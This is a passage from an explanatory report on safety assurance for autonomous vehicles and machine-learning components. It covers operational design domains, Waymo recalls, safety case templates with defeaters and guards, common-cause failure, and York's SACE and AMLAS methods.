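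Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but when a person was under the car, the safest response was to stay still. An ODD that describes only roads, weather and traffic does not distinguish these two situations. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) also cites research in which the timing of the manoeuvre and how the vehicle stopped affected safety after a fault.

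### Closed lanes and changed software

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction, mentioned earlier, shows how a permitted road can change overnight. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

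Better maps can help with closures that a road authority announces, but not with a lane that a crew closes ten minutes before the taxi arrives, so the car has to recognise cones and signs itself. Recognising them is not enough if another part of the software can override that recognition, as Waymo's second explanation implies.

The vehicle can also change while its environment stays the same. Waymo's taxis have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the taxis predict what other road users will do. As a result, a taxi that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as being in the way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations but no collisions. The ODD had not changed, but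 the evidence that the taxis could handle school buses came from older software.

Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but it does not seem to have solved the problem. The NTSB opened an investigation of encounters between Waymo's taxis and school buses in Austin, including one on 12 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, since most of the violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

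### Deriving the domain from data

If experts cannot list the right conditions in advance, engineers can try to infer them from records of operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per measured parameter, such as speed or altitude. Each point xᵢ gives any other condition x an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is highest at the recorded point and falls away in a bell curve. The curves are wide where records lie close together and narrow around isolated ones. The method then combines the N affinities:

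α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × ... × (1 − α_N(x))

Suppose two recorded flights give a new condition affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, and all other records are too far away to matter. The combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. The researchers use held-back records to set the threshold so that the method wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. If they also have conditions known to lie outside the ODD, the program shrinks the nearby curves until those conditions have very low affinity.

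The researchers tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal ones. They built the domains from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively and compared them with a known ODD at a million further points. The derived domains were cautious. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted belonged to the known ODD, compared with 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal one if it had accepted every point. At the chosen threshold, however, the method recognised only 59% and 46% of the points that belonged to the ODD, because the records did not cover large parts of it.

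The method can also represent holes in a domain. In another test on the vertical part, the researchers removed a region from the data and checked new points inside it. The smallest convex shape around the remaining data wrongly accepted 55% of these points. The new method accepted 4%, or about 0.6% once it had examples from the excluded region.

This method can find combinations of known parameters that experts would struggle to write down. But as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the derived ODD shows where records are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If a fleet had often driven through shallow floods without harm, such floods would fall inside its derived ODD. If nobody had recorded water depth, the method could not separate flooded roads from wet ones. The researchers also drew their test points from the same processes that generated the records, so they have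 not shown how the method performs when conditions change. They present the derived ODD as one piece of evidence for a safety case and expect engineers to keep using expert knowledge.

### Searching for failures

Another approach looks for the conditions in which a model fails. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a large language model to choose the tests. People first define categories and the possible values in each. The language model picks one value from each category, a second program turns the resulting description into an image, and the model under test passes or fails. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results to estimate where further failures are likely and how uncertain that estimate is. In a set fraction of steps, this estimate overrides the language model's choice.

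The researchers first trained a small network to recognise digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. They left every 7, every cyan digit or ten random combinations out of the training data, so they knew where the network should fail. The search worked much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the missing combinations were scattered. This weakness is largely unavoidable, because no search can infer where the next failure will be if the failures follow no pattern.

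They then tested AirTrack, an existing system that detects other aircraft, without planting any faults. Five categories, including time of day, cloud cover and background, gave 1,440 combinations. The guided search found failures faster than a search that made random choices in the same fraction of steps. Letting the language model consult the statistical estimates worked considerably worse than overriding its choices, partly because the model could repeat earlier tests.

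AutoODD comes closer to what Ryan and McDermid want, because it queries the trained model instead of relying on its designers' expectations. It could discover, for instance, that a detector fails at sunset over industrial buildings, even if no expert had suspected that combination. It cannot find failures caused by anything outside its categories, and Martin and colleagues leave an open-vocabulary version to future work. The aircraft images were also artificial, so engineers would need to confirm each failure with a real camera before excluding the condition from an ODD.

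### Narrowing the domain after an incident

Companies usually respond to an incident by excluding the conditions in which it happened. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo stopped its taxis from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It used weather-related controls and map changes to do this while it worked on a permanent remedy. A company that owns its fleet can impose such limits within hours, without first understanding why the software failed. But the limits depend on predicting where floods will occur, so a burst water main on a dry day could still flood a road that the taxis are allowed to use.

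Waymo's freeway restrictions show how hard it is to widen an ODD again after narrowing it. After the incidents in May, the company updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports that Waymo's taxis entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more did so on 9 November. Waymo says none of these events caused a collision or an injury.

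California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, so the company's ODD now excludes them in practice, although the written version includes all types of road. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesman as saying that the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

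Excluding freeways prevents the taxis from entering closed freeway lanes, but it moves some journeys onto streets with more junctions and pedestrians. It also removes a source of evidence, because a month without freeway incidents provides no evidence about a new version of the software if no car has used a freeway. California's order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo will need simulations, closed tracks or tests in other states to show that its next correction works.

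## What do safety case templates for autonomous systems contain?

A company that corrects its software after an incident has to connect simulations, track tests and road trials to one conclusion about safety. A safety case template outlines that argument. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at the British safety consultancy Adelard published a detailed set for systems that include machine learning. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the work.

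Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a surveillance drone and a transport vehicle that carries equipment over fairly well-managed ground, such as roads and grass but not marsh or minefields. Both have only passive defences, such as armour plating, so safety should seldom conflict with the mission, though members of the public, animals and ordinary vehicles may be nearby. Bloomfield and colleagues call these uses "rather modest" and say they chose them partly because it is hard to justify the safety of any system based on machine learning.

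Templates differ in how much thinking they leave to the user. In a template for a will, a lawyer has already done the reasoning and the user fills in the details, while a word-processor template provides only the layout. The Adelard templates are meant as scaffolding that provides claims, suggested evidence and likely objections, but engineers still have to work out why the argument holds for their own system.

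### Five kinds of reasoning step

A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers replace it, step by step, with narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The templates use the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, which allows five kinds of step, called blocks. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived the blocks from the structure of real cases. The examples below are invented and concern a transport vehicle that must not hit pedestrians.

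| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a claim more precise | "Safe around people" becomes "stops before reaching anyone standing 6 metres ahead, at up to 15 km/h" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | The vehicle stops in time if it detects the person and its brakes work |
| Calculation or proof | Derives a value | At 15 km/h, a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s² give a stopping distance of about 5 metres |
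| Substitution | Replaces one object with an equivalent one | What is true of the prototype's brakes is true of the production vehicle's |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to a result | A track report supports the claim that the prototype braked at 3 m/s² or more in all 200 tests |

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) already used the same five blocks for road vehicles, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied three of them to general-purpose AI.

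A block usually also needs a side claim, which justifies the step. For the decomposition in the table, the side claim is that only detection and braking have to work. This is false, because the software must also decide to brake. A gap of this kind let a Waymo taxi drive into the San Antonio flood. Writing out the side claim would give an engineer a better chance of noticing the gap and adding a third claim about the decision.

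Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe the method behind the templates in *Assurance 2.0*. They want each step to be deductive where possible, meaning that the broader claim must be true if the narrower claims and the side claim are true. In an inductive step, the narrower claims only make the broader one more likely. The deductive standard is useful because it turns a gap in the reasoning into a specific statement that a reviewer can challenge. It also moves much of the difficulty into the side claims, since "nothing else can go wrong" is much harder to support than "the brakes work". Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their outlines for brevity, but say a real safety case would have to state and justify them.

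For evidence, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates what a test measured from what the result means. The track report records measurements of 200 stops by a prototype. The further claim that the production vehicle will brake well enough in service needs its own reasons, such as identical brakes and similar road surfaces.

### Recording the doubts

The templates distinguish two kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the vehicle needed 8 metres to stop. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the vehicle was empty in all 200 braking tests, it might still stop in time with a full load, but the tests are poor evidence that it will.

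Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for undercutting defeaters by asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the weight of evidence e for a claim c, which they take from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the empty vehicle would have a 99% chance of passing its tests if the loaded vehicle were safe, and a 90% chance if it were not. The measure is then 0.09 / 1.89, or about 0.05, so the tests hardly distinguish a safe vehicle from an unsafe one. If the engineers tested the loaded vehicle instead, an unsafe one might have only a 5% chance of passing, and the measure would be about 0.90. Engineers rarely know these probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally. Their example is the claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass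 N tests if the testers ignore the failures in between, so the claim should specify N successes in a row and no other failures.

A defeater can start as a vague note that something seems to be missing. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that the claim it concerns, and every claim that depends on that one, up to the top of the case, then count as unsupported until someone investigates. If the defeater proves correct, the engineers change the argument or the system or, if the flaw is small enough, explicitly accept it as a residual risk. If it proves mistaken, they record why, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. They could settle the doubt about the empty vehicle by repeating the tests with a full load. *Defeater Cards* (2026) notes that defeaters also emerge during regulatory audits and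 maintenance, and proposes a standard record for documenting them, with examples from small drones.

The 2021 templates place a list of doubts beside the claim they affect. A side claim must then justify that the list includes every relevant doubt, which is again hard to show. Engineers usually judge in words whether they have reduced each doubt enough, because there is not yet a reliable way to calculate confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway, who studied 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Even with simple multiplication, if a case depends on 20 independent claims and the engineers are 95% confident in each, their confidence that all 20 are true is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

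### Three claims at the top

The top claim in the templates is that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues take this to mean that it meets all its safety requirements well enough for the people responsible to sign it off, which typically includes showing that its risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Three claims support it:

- The requirements capture all the behaviour that safety depends on.
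- The system meets the requirements when it enters service.
- The system will continue to meet them.

The division resembles the three-part safety case common in British defence. It helps reviewers because each claim can fail while the other two hold. A vehicle may meet a requirement to stop for anyone standing in its path and still hit a kneeling worker, because the requirement was wrong. The requirements and hazard analysis templates support the first claim, the monitor and sensor templates mainly support the second, and the adaptation template supports the third.

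### Requirements and hazards

To show that the requirements capture safety, a developer has to argue that they are well defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are clear, consistent, feasible and testable. A complete set covers every applicable safety issue, including those in law and policy. Requirements are valid if a system that meets them will have acceptable risk. Suitable evidence includes minutes of expert reviews, a table that links every known hazard to a requirement, records of compliance with standards, and a cost-benefit analysis of possible safety measures.

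Nobody can write down exactly how a person looks to a camera, so developers of machine learning components supply labelled images instead. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the training data as a learned component's detailed requirements and apply the same criteria to them as to other requirements. A requirement is badly defined if the box around a car in a training image cuts off its rear, and the requirements may be incomplete if no image shows a kneeling worker. For a system that learns from rewards and penalties, the rewards and penalties are the requirements, and they should not conflict.

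One defeater is that engineers can't trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained network. In ordinary software, they can often point to the lines of code that make a vehicle stop for people, but with a neural network they can point only to the training images, the test results and the network as a whole. The suggested answer is to link more tests to each requirement, or to narrow the requirement to something the developers can demonstrate. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the doubt but does not remove it, because tests show only that the network handles the examples in them. A narrower requirement also makes the system less useful, and its users have to know about the new limit.

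The requirements can be complete only if someone has found the hazards. The hazard analysis template has three claims about what goes into the analysis: the criteria for judging risk are adequate, the method is appropriate, and the analysts are competent. Three more claims are that the results include all relevant accident scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls. Developers can support these claims with approved risk criteria, checks on their simulation tools, staff qualifications, review minutes and incident reports. They can also check whether the operational design domain (ODD) is complete and then look for hazards inside it.

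Removing the driver from a vehicle changes this analysis, because there is one fewer person to injure but also nobody on board to brake when the software fails. The analysts must also decide which software errors are dangerous. Mistaking a lorry for a bus may be harmless, while mistaking a worker for a bush could be fatal, so a detector's overall error rate is a poor guide to how often it will cause a hazard.

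Bloomfield and colleagues list as a defeater the difficulty of quantifying how likely machine learning is to fail. They suggest consulting specialists, assuming the worst case, or starting with a limited deployment to gain experience. The worst-case assumption is the easiest to defend, but if the engineers assume that the detector may miss a person at any moment, something other than the detector has to prevent the accident.

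Both templates also depend heavily on "suitably qualified and experienced personnel", whose reviews appear as evidence throughout. Bloomfield and colleagues list the scarcity of such people as a defeater, and propose training staff and enlarging the team. Until a developer does this, it can follow every branch of the template and still have a weak case, because much of the evidence is expert judgement.

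### A sensor with three guards

The monitor template is for systems in which a simpler component checks a complex one that engineers can't fully verify. Nuclear power stations and financial exchanges use similar protection. In the template's example, the complex component is a camera-based sensor that uses machine learning. The developer has to show that the sensor performs as required, that guards detect when the system may be leaving its permitted region, and that a recovery action then brings it back. The developer also has to justify a side claim that these parts together make the system safe. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this structure unremarkable and emphasize the reasoning behind the side claim.

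A monitor is feasible only if engineers can identify a region of operation that is safe, useful and easier to verify than the learned component. A speed limit in fog meets these conditions, but "there is no person in this image" does not, because checking it is as hard as the sensor's task.

The template describes three kinds of guard:

- An environmental guard checks whether the conditions and inputs are ones the sensor can handle. For example, a light meter can detect that it is too dark for a drone's camera.
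- A health guard checks the state of the learned model, including how stable its answers are.
- A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with known limits, such as the maximum speed in bad weather.

Darkness is easy to measure, but an environmental guard may also have to recognise subtler differences from the training data. One approach is to train the network to produce a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, along with its prediction p. During training, the developers mix the prediction with the correct answer y before calculating the error:

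p′ = cp + (1 − c)y

If the correct answer is 1 and the network predicts 0.2 with a confidence of 0.25, the adjusted prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The error is then much smaller than with full confidence. A separate penalty for low confidence prevents the network from minimising its error by always outputting zero confidence. After training, low confidence can indicate an unfamiliar input. The confidence value is not a probability, so 0.25 does not mean that the network is right a quarter of the time. Engineers have to find a safe threshold through tests, and do so again whenever the model changes.

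A health guard can use attribution-based confidence. This method estimates which features of an input contributed most to the prediction, alters those features at random, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. If the model still predicts "person" for 92 of 100 altered images, the confidence is 0.92. A low value suggests that small changes to the input could change the prediction. However, the method can give high confidence to a wrong prediction. The model might label an unfamiliar machine as a bush in all 100 versions of the image, so Bloomfield and colleagues would use this method only with other guards.

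Behaviour guards work best for simple quantities. A guard can easily reject an impossible speed reading, but a false "no obstacle ahead" is hard to catch because it looks like a normal output. Engineers also can't set limits for complex behaviour unless they can specify the acceptable range.

When a guard detects a problem, the system might correct its course, slow down, halt or return to its starting point. Evidence for the guards includes design documents and test reports. For statistical guards, developers also need simulations and trials, probably with more varied data than they used to validate the sensor.

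Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because guards need more assurance than the sensor they check. The learned confidence value is hard to reconcile with this choice, because the same network produces both the prediction and the warning about it. They acknowledge that such a measure is too closely related to the sensor to be enough on its own.

### When the sensor and the guard fail together

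The same problem can affect guards that look separate. Fog can blind a camera and the second camera that checks it, and a fault in satellite positioning can mislead every component that uses it. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and Bloomfield and colleagues list it as a defeater of the whole monitor design.

As an invented example, suppose the sensor fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to work). The engineers test the guard on simulated sensor failures and find that it misses 1 in 100. If the guard's misses are independent of whatever causes the sensor to fail, both will fail on the same demand once in 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 demands.

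Now suppose that a tenth of real sensor failures happen in fog, which always disables the guard as well. The guard still catches 99 in 100 of the rest. The probability that both fail is:

0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

That is about once in 9,200 demands, nearly 11 times as often as the engineers calculated. The table shows what they could gain from two improvements.

| Sensor failures that always disable the guard | Other sensor failures the guard misses | Both fail |
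|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9,200 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 50,000 |

Making the guard ten times better at catching the other failures barely changes the result, because fog accounts for most of the cases in which both fail. Cutting the shared failures to a tenth makes the combination more than five times safer. The engineers should therefore find and remove shared causes before they refine a guard that already works well in ordinary conditions.

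The template's answers follow the same logic. The guard can use a different type of input, such as radar, and run on a different computer. If some dependence remains, the developer should justify the amount and include it in the calculation. To find shared causes, engineers can test the guard on the sensor's real failures, since simulated failures include only the causes that somebody thought of. Real failures are slow to collect. At one failure in 1,000 demands, collecting 30 would take about 30,000 demands, and only about three of those failures would involve fog.

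Calculations that assume independence can make a system look more reliable than it is. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of five sensors that each detect 90% of objects. If the sensors are independent, at least three of them will detect an object about 99.1% of the time, but the paper warns that all five could miss an object that was absent from the training data.

They also report data that suggest how strong such dependence can be. On a standard set of videos, one of the better pedestrian-tracking systems missed about 24% of the people in individual frames, and it followed 21.9% of the people for less than a fifth of the time they were in view. If each miss were independent of the last, the system would almost never have lost anyone for that long. It seems to have missed the same people repeatedly, so 20 frames provided far less protection than 20 independent chances to see someone.

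### Evidence for a learned sensor

A guard makes the system less dependent on the sensor, but the developer still needs to know how often the sensor fails. The sensor template separates how the developers built the sensor from how it performs. The development claims cover the choice of algorithm, the data, the training process and the software tools. The data should be sufficient, varied, checked for errors and contain the features that matter for the task. Evidence of performance comes from real and simulated trials.

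A side claim has to justify combining the development evidence with the trial results. For example, engineers might estimate the failure rate from the development evidence and then update that estimate with the trial results. Bloomfield and colleagues call this side claim "extremely important and technically challenging", and they doubt that a testing programme alone could show that a self-driving vehicle is reliable in all environments.

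Each kind of trial has its own weakness. In a simulation, engineers can stage a collision safely and repeat it exactly, but the images may be unrealistic and the camera won't shake as it would on real ground. A test track provides real inputs at low risk, though tests are harder to repeat. Public roads add unplanned events and put people at risk. If a reviewer objects that the simulations were not realistic enough, the suggested answer is to use several simulations of different fidelity and to focus physical trials on whatever the simulations represent badly.

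Accuracy can be misleading when the object to be detected is rare. A detector for something that occurs in 1% of images can be 99% accurate by never reporting it. Engineers usually report two other measures instead: recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object makes the detector find more objects but also raise more false alarms. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds in one number between 0 and 1. This is useful for comparing detectors, but a vehicle operates at one threshold, and a safety case should give the results for that threshold.

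Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment by Possatti and colleagues on detecting traffic lights. A detector using only camera images had an average precision of 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one, although its training data included images from all three countries. When the researchers added satellite positioning and a map of the lights, the system correctly identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres. Most of its errors were failures to detect a light, and it rarely confused red with green.

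This last detail helps to answer the defeater that performance measures may not measure safety. The suggested response is to connect each measure to the hazard analysis. If a vehicle expects a traffic light but cannot see it, it can assume the light is red, so missing a light may only cause a delay. Mistaking red for green can cause a crash, so that error should have a separate claim with a much stricter limit. But the safe response to a missed light works only where the map is correct, so the safety case also depends on somebody keeping the map up to date.

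### Changes after deployment

The adaptation template covers changes to the system, its supporting infrastructure and the world around it. Its three main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developer implements and deploys them correctly, and that an adequate process exists for handling change. The process has to work at different speeds. A failed component or an attack needs an immediate response, while a security update may take longer and a change in the law may take longer still.

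As evidence, the developer can provide an assessment of how each change affects requirements and hazards, test results for the new version, a plan for releasing it, and an updated safety case. Tests of a retrained model should cover what it could already do as well as what the developers meant to improve, to catch side effects like the one behind Waymo's trouble with school buses.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend introducing uncertain changes gradually, so that a problem shows up in a few vehicles before it reaches the whole fleet. Different versions will then be operating together, and the developer has to show that they interact safely. Delaying an update that corrects a serious flaw can also be dangerous, so they want developers to compare the risk of changing the system with the risk of leaving it alone.

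One defeater in this template is that a system may change too often for the process to keep up, for instance because it keeps learning during operation. The proposed answer is to monitor its performance continuously and to fix in advance the range within which its parameters may change. A developer could then approve the range once instead of each small adjustment. This works if every combination of values within the range is safe, which is difficult to establish for a neural network with millions of parameters. For such a network, limits on its behaviour would probably be easier to justify than limits on its parameters.

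### Omissions and validation

Bloomfield and colleagues leave several subjects for others or for later work, the largest being how people and the system work together. The templates mention remote monitoring, operator training and the danger that a person reviewing a machine's decision will simply follow it, but they contain no argument that a human supervisor will notice a problem and respond in time. A developer who relies on a supervisor as one of the guards would have to write that argument without a template. The death in Tempe, where the test car's safety driver was distracted, shows that a lapse in supervision can be fatal.

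The templates also do not cover the platforms on which machine learning runs, including software libraries and their implementation. A correct model can still give a wrong or late answer if a library has a fault or the computer is overloaded. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this subject important, partly because of California's records of why self-driving cars handed control back to their drivers. They expect that engineers can assure the platforms largely with traditional methods, such as automated code analysis. The templates cover fairness and other ethical principles only briefly, and do not cover the ethics and legality of autonomous weapons.

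The reported validation is thin. Adelard held two workshops in mid-2020, one on requirements and one on sensors, guards and monitors. Participants included Ministry of Defence and Dstl staff and experts on autonomous systems from the United States and Germany. The participants proposed defeaters, many of which appear in the published tables. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the templates were well received, and that the defeaters raised against the requirements template all concerned something already represented in the overall case. They take this as some assurance that the structure is sound.

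Expert approval of the templates is weak assurance, because almost any objection could fit under claims as broad as "the requirements are complete." It also does not show that engineers who use the templates find more hazards than engineers who do not. When the report appeared, the templates had not yet been completed for a real system. The planned next step was to complete them for a specific autonomous vehicle, which would require supplying the side claims and evidence that the report's examples leave blank.

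## How does the operational design domain enter the safety argument?

The claims in a safety case hold only under stated conditions, many of which come from the ODD. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could assist residents of a retirement home or work in a factory. The robot may be physically the same in both places, but the hazards and the measures against them differ. So when engineers change the ODD, they have to reassess each claim that depends on what they changed.

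Narrowing an ODD can require new evidence, just as widening it does. A claim that holds in every permitted condition still holds after engineers remove some of those conditions, but a claim about an average may not. Suppose a delivery robot makes 90% of its trips across open floors, with one collision per 10,000 trips, and 10% through a kitchen corridor, with one collision per 1,000 trips. Its overall rate is 1.9 collisions per 10,000 trips. If the owner narrows the ODD to the kitchen corridor, the rate rises to 10 per 10,000.

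### An argument that divides at the boundary

None of the Adelard templates is devoted to the ODD. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) bases the first division of its argument on the ODD. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. One branch covers operation inside the defined context, and the other covers operation outside it.

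SACE, which York first issued in 2022, combines safety case patterns with a process for producing the evidence. It does not define "sufficiently safe". Developers have to settle that beforehand, which can be difficult. When the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority.

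The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), an alternative to CAE. In GSN, context has its own symbol, which is linked to the claim it qualifies. A black square on the link means that engineers must also argue that the context is right. SACE puts this square on the link to the definition of the operating context.

### Stage 1: defining the context

SACE has eight stages, and the first produces the argument for the operating context. Its running example is a robot that delivers small packages around an office.

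Engineers begin with what the robot can do on its own. It can drive itself, but a person has to load and unload it. The safety case therefore needs no claim about the robot lifting packages, though it does rely on people loading them safely.

The second activity is to define and validate the ODD. SACE calls it the operational domain model, a term meant to suit robots, ships and medical devices as well as cars. The ODD has to cover people and objects that play no part in the robot's task, because the robot may meet them anyway. The main difficulty is choosing the level of detail. An entry for "walls and doors" is too coarse, because lidar, which measures distances with laser light, may not detect translucent ones. The ODD should therefore also specify materials. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, it should distinguish children from adults. But too much detail creates more combinations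 than anyone can analyse.

*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* recommends starting with a short description of the operating context and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows the need. For example, moisture might matter because it makes the floor slippery or because it obscures a lens, but engineers cannot tell which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera. An entry for rainfall would also not cover moisture from a spilled drink.

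Next, engineers list the operating scenarios. A robot in a corridor that people also use is a scene, or snapshot. It becomes a scenario when the robot and a person approach the same right-angled corner from opposite directions. An ODD can permit corridors and people even if nobody has considered that corner. To validate the list of scenarios, experienced reviewers can examine it, watch simulations and compare it with records from robots in service.

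In the fourth activity, engineers fill in the argument pattern with the results. In simplified form, it contains these claims:

- The operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation.
  - The ODD correctly defines where the robot can safely use its capabilities.
    - It includes every element that could affect safety.
    - It describes each element in appropriate detail.
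  - The list of relevant operating scenarios is complete and correct.

The evidence consists of the ODD and reports on the validation of the ODD and the scenarios. It can hardly support a claim of completeness, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can specify every scenario in an open environment such as an urban street. A weaker claim about how often unlisted scenarios occur would be easier to test. For example, if 1,000 hours of field records contain no unlisted scenario, engineers can be about 95% confident that such scenarios occur less than once every 330 hours, provided that they arise independently and future conditions resemble the sample.

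The claim about the ODD is also partly circular, because it assumes that the robot can work safely throughout the ODD, which the rest of the safety case is supposed to establish. In practice, engineers treat the first ODD as a proposal and return to Stage 1 when later stages contradict it.

### The later stages

In Stage 2, engineers look for hazards by combining a scenario, a state of the environment and a decision. At each decision, they compare what is there with what the robot has detected. If the robot has not detected a chair in its way and carries on, it hits the chair. Correct perception does not rule out a hazard either, because a robot that detects the chair and stops may obstruct the corridor.

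Stage 3 turns these hazards into requirements for how the whole system behaves, such as keeping a safe distance. It can also define a reduced operating domain for use after a fault. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue slowly to a safe place, using only its short-range ones. Stages 4 and 5 divide the requirements among components and check that the design can meet them.

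Stage 6 covers hazards that the design introduces. For example, low sun may dazzle a shuttle's cameras and cause the shuttle to drive too close to the footpath. Engineers can then add a sensor or tighten the operating limits. In Stage 8, they use tests, simulations or mathematical proofs to show that the system meets its requirements, and must justify how well the tests cover the ODD.

Stage 7 supplies the other main branch of the argument, which covers operation outside the ODD. Engineers must show that the system recognises when it is leaving the ODD, remains safe while crossing the boundary, and has a strategy that keeps the risk acceptable once outside. The system can use an indirect measurement to recognise the boundary. For example, a car could treat the rain level that triggers its fastest wiper setting as the edge of its ODD, if that level is below the permitted maximum.

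SACE distinguishes four states for analysing how a system crosses the ODD boundary, according to whether the system is inside or outside the ODD and whether it is operating autonomously. The most obvious danger is leaving the ODD while still autonomous, but switching autonomy off can also be dangerous. For example, an autonomous ship in a channel of varying width may repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back. If it hands over control unexpectedly in a wide channel, the crew may not be ready. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers can need around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 70 mph, the car travels about 1.1 kilometres in that time.

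A response that is safe inside the ODD may be unsafe outside it. For example, a drone that loses contact with its base might normally land, but landing would be unsafe if the wind had blown it out to sea.

### Requirements for a learned component

When a requirement falls on a component that uses machine learning, engineers can continue with York's companion method, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) first set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS starts from a description of the system and its environment and the safety requirements that the system-level analysis assigned to the component. It then covers the model's requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

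Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a car that must obey stop signs:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
| Component | Report a sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames |
| Component | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
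| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across a list of conditions |
| Data | Include examples of every viable combination of those conditions |

The ODD determines the list of conditions. The list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it, which makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. If the car drove only by day and the list omitted "dark", there would be 1,152. Extending the ODD to night would add as many as 576 combinations to the data requirement.

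The step from component requirements to model requirements is the hardest to justify. A mean average precision of 0.90 does not by itself show that the detector finds a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must separately show that a model with their chosen score meets the three component requirements.

A weakness in the model can also restrict the ODD, as with the aircraft's runway detector. In an illustrative test, the detector's score falls below 0.90 when artificial fog exceeds 0.5 on the test's own scale. Comparing that limit with the fog that the ODD permits requires converting it to metres of visibility.

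AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment. Paterson and colleagues say that generative models, such as large language models, are not their primary concern. McDermid and colleagues report wider experience with AMLAS than with SACE. They also acknowledge that their approach does not specify exactly how much evidence is enough.

### A list of topics and an outline argument

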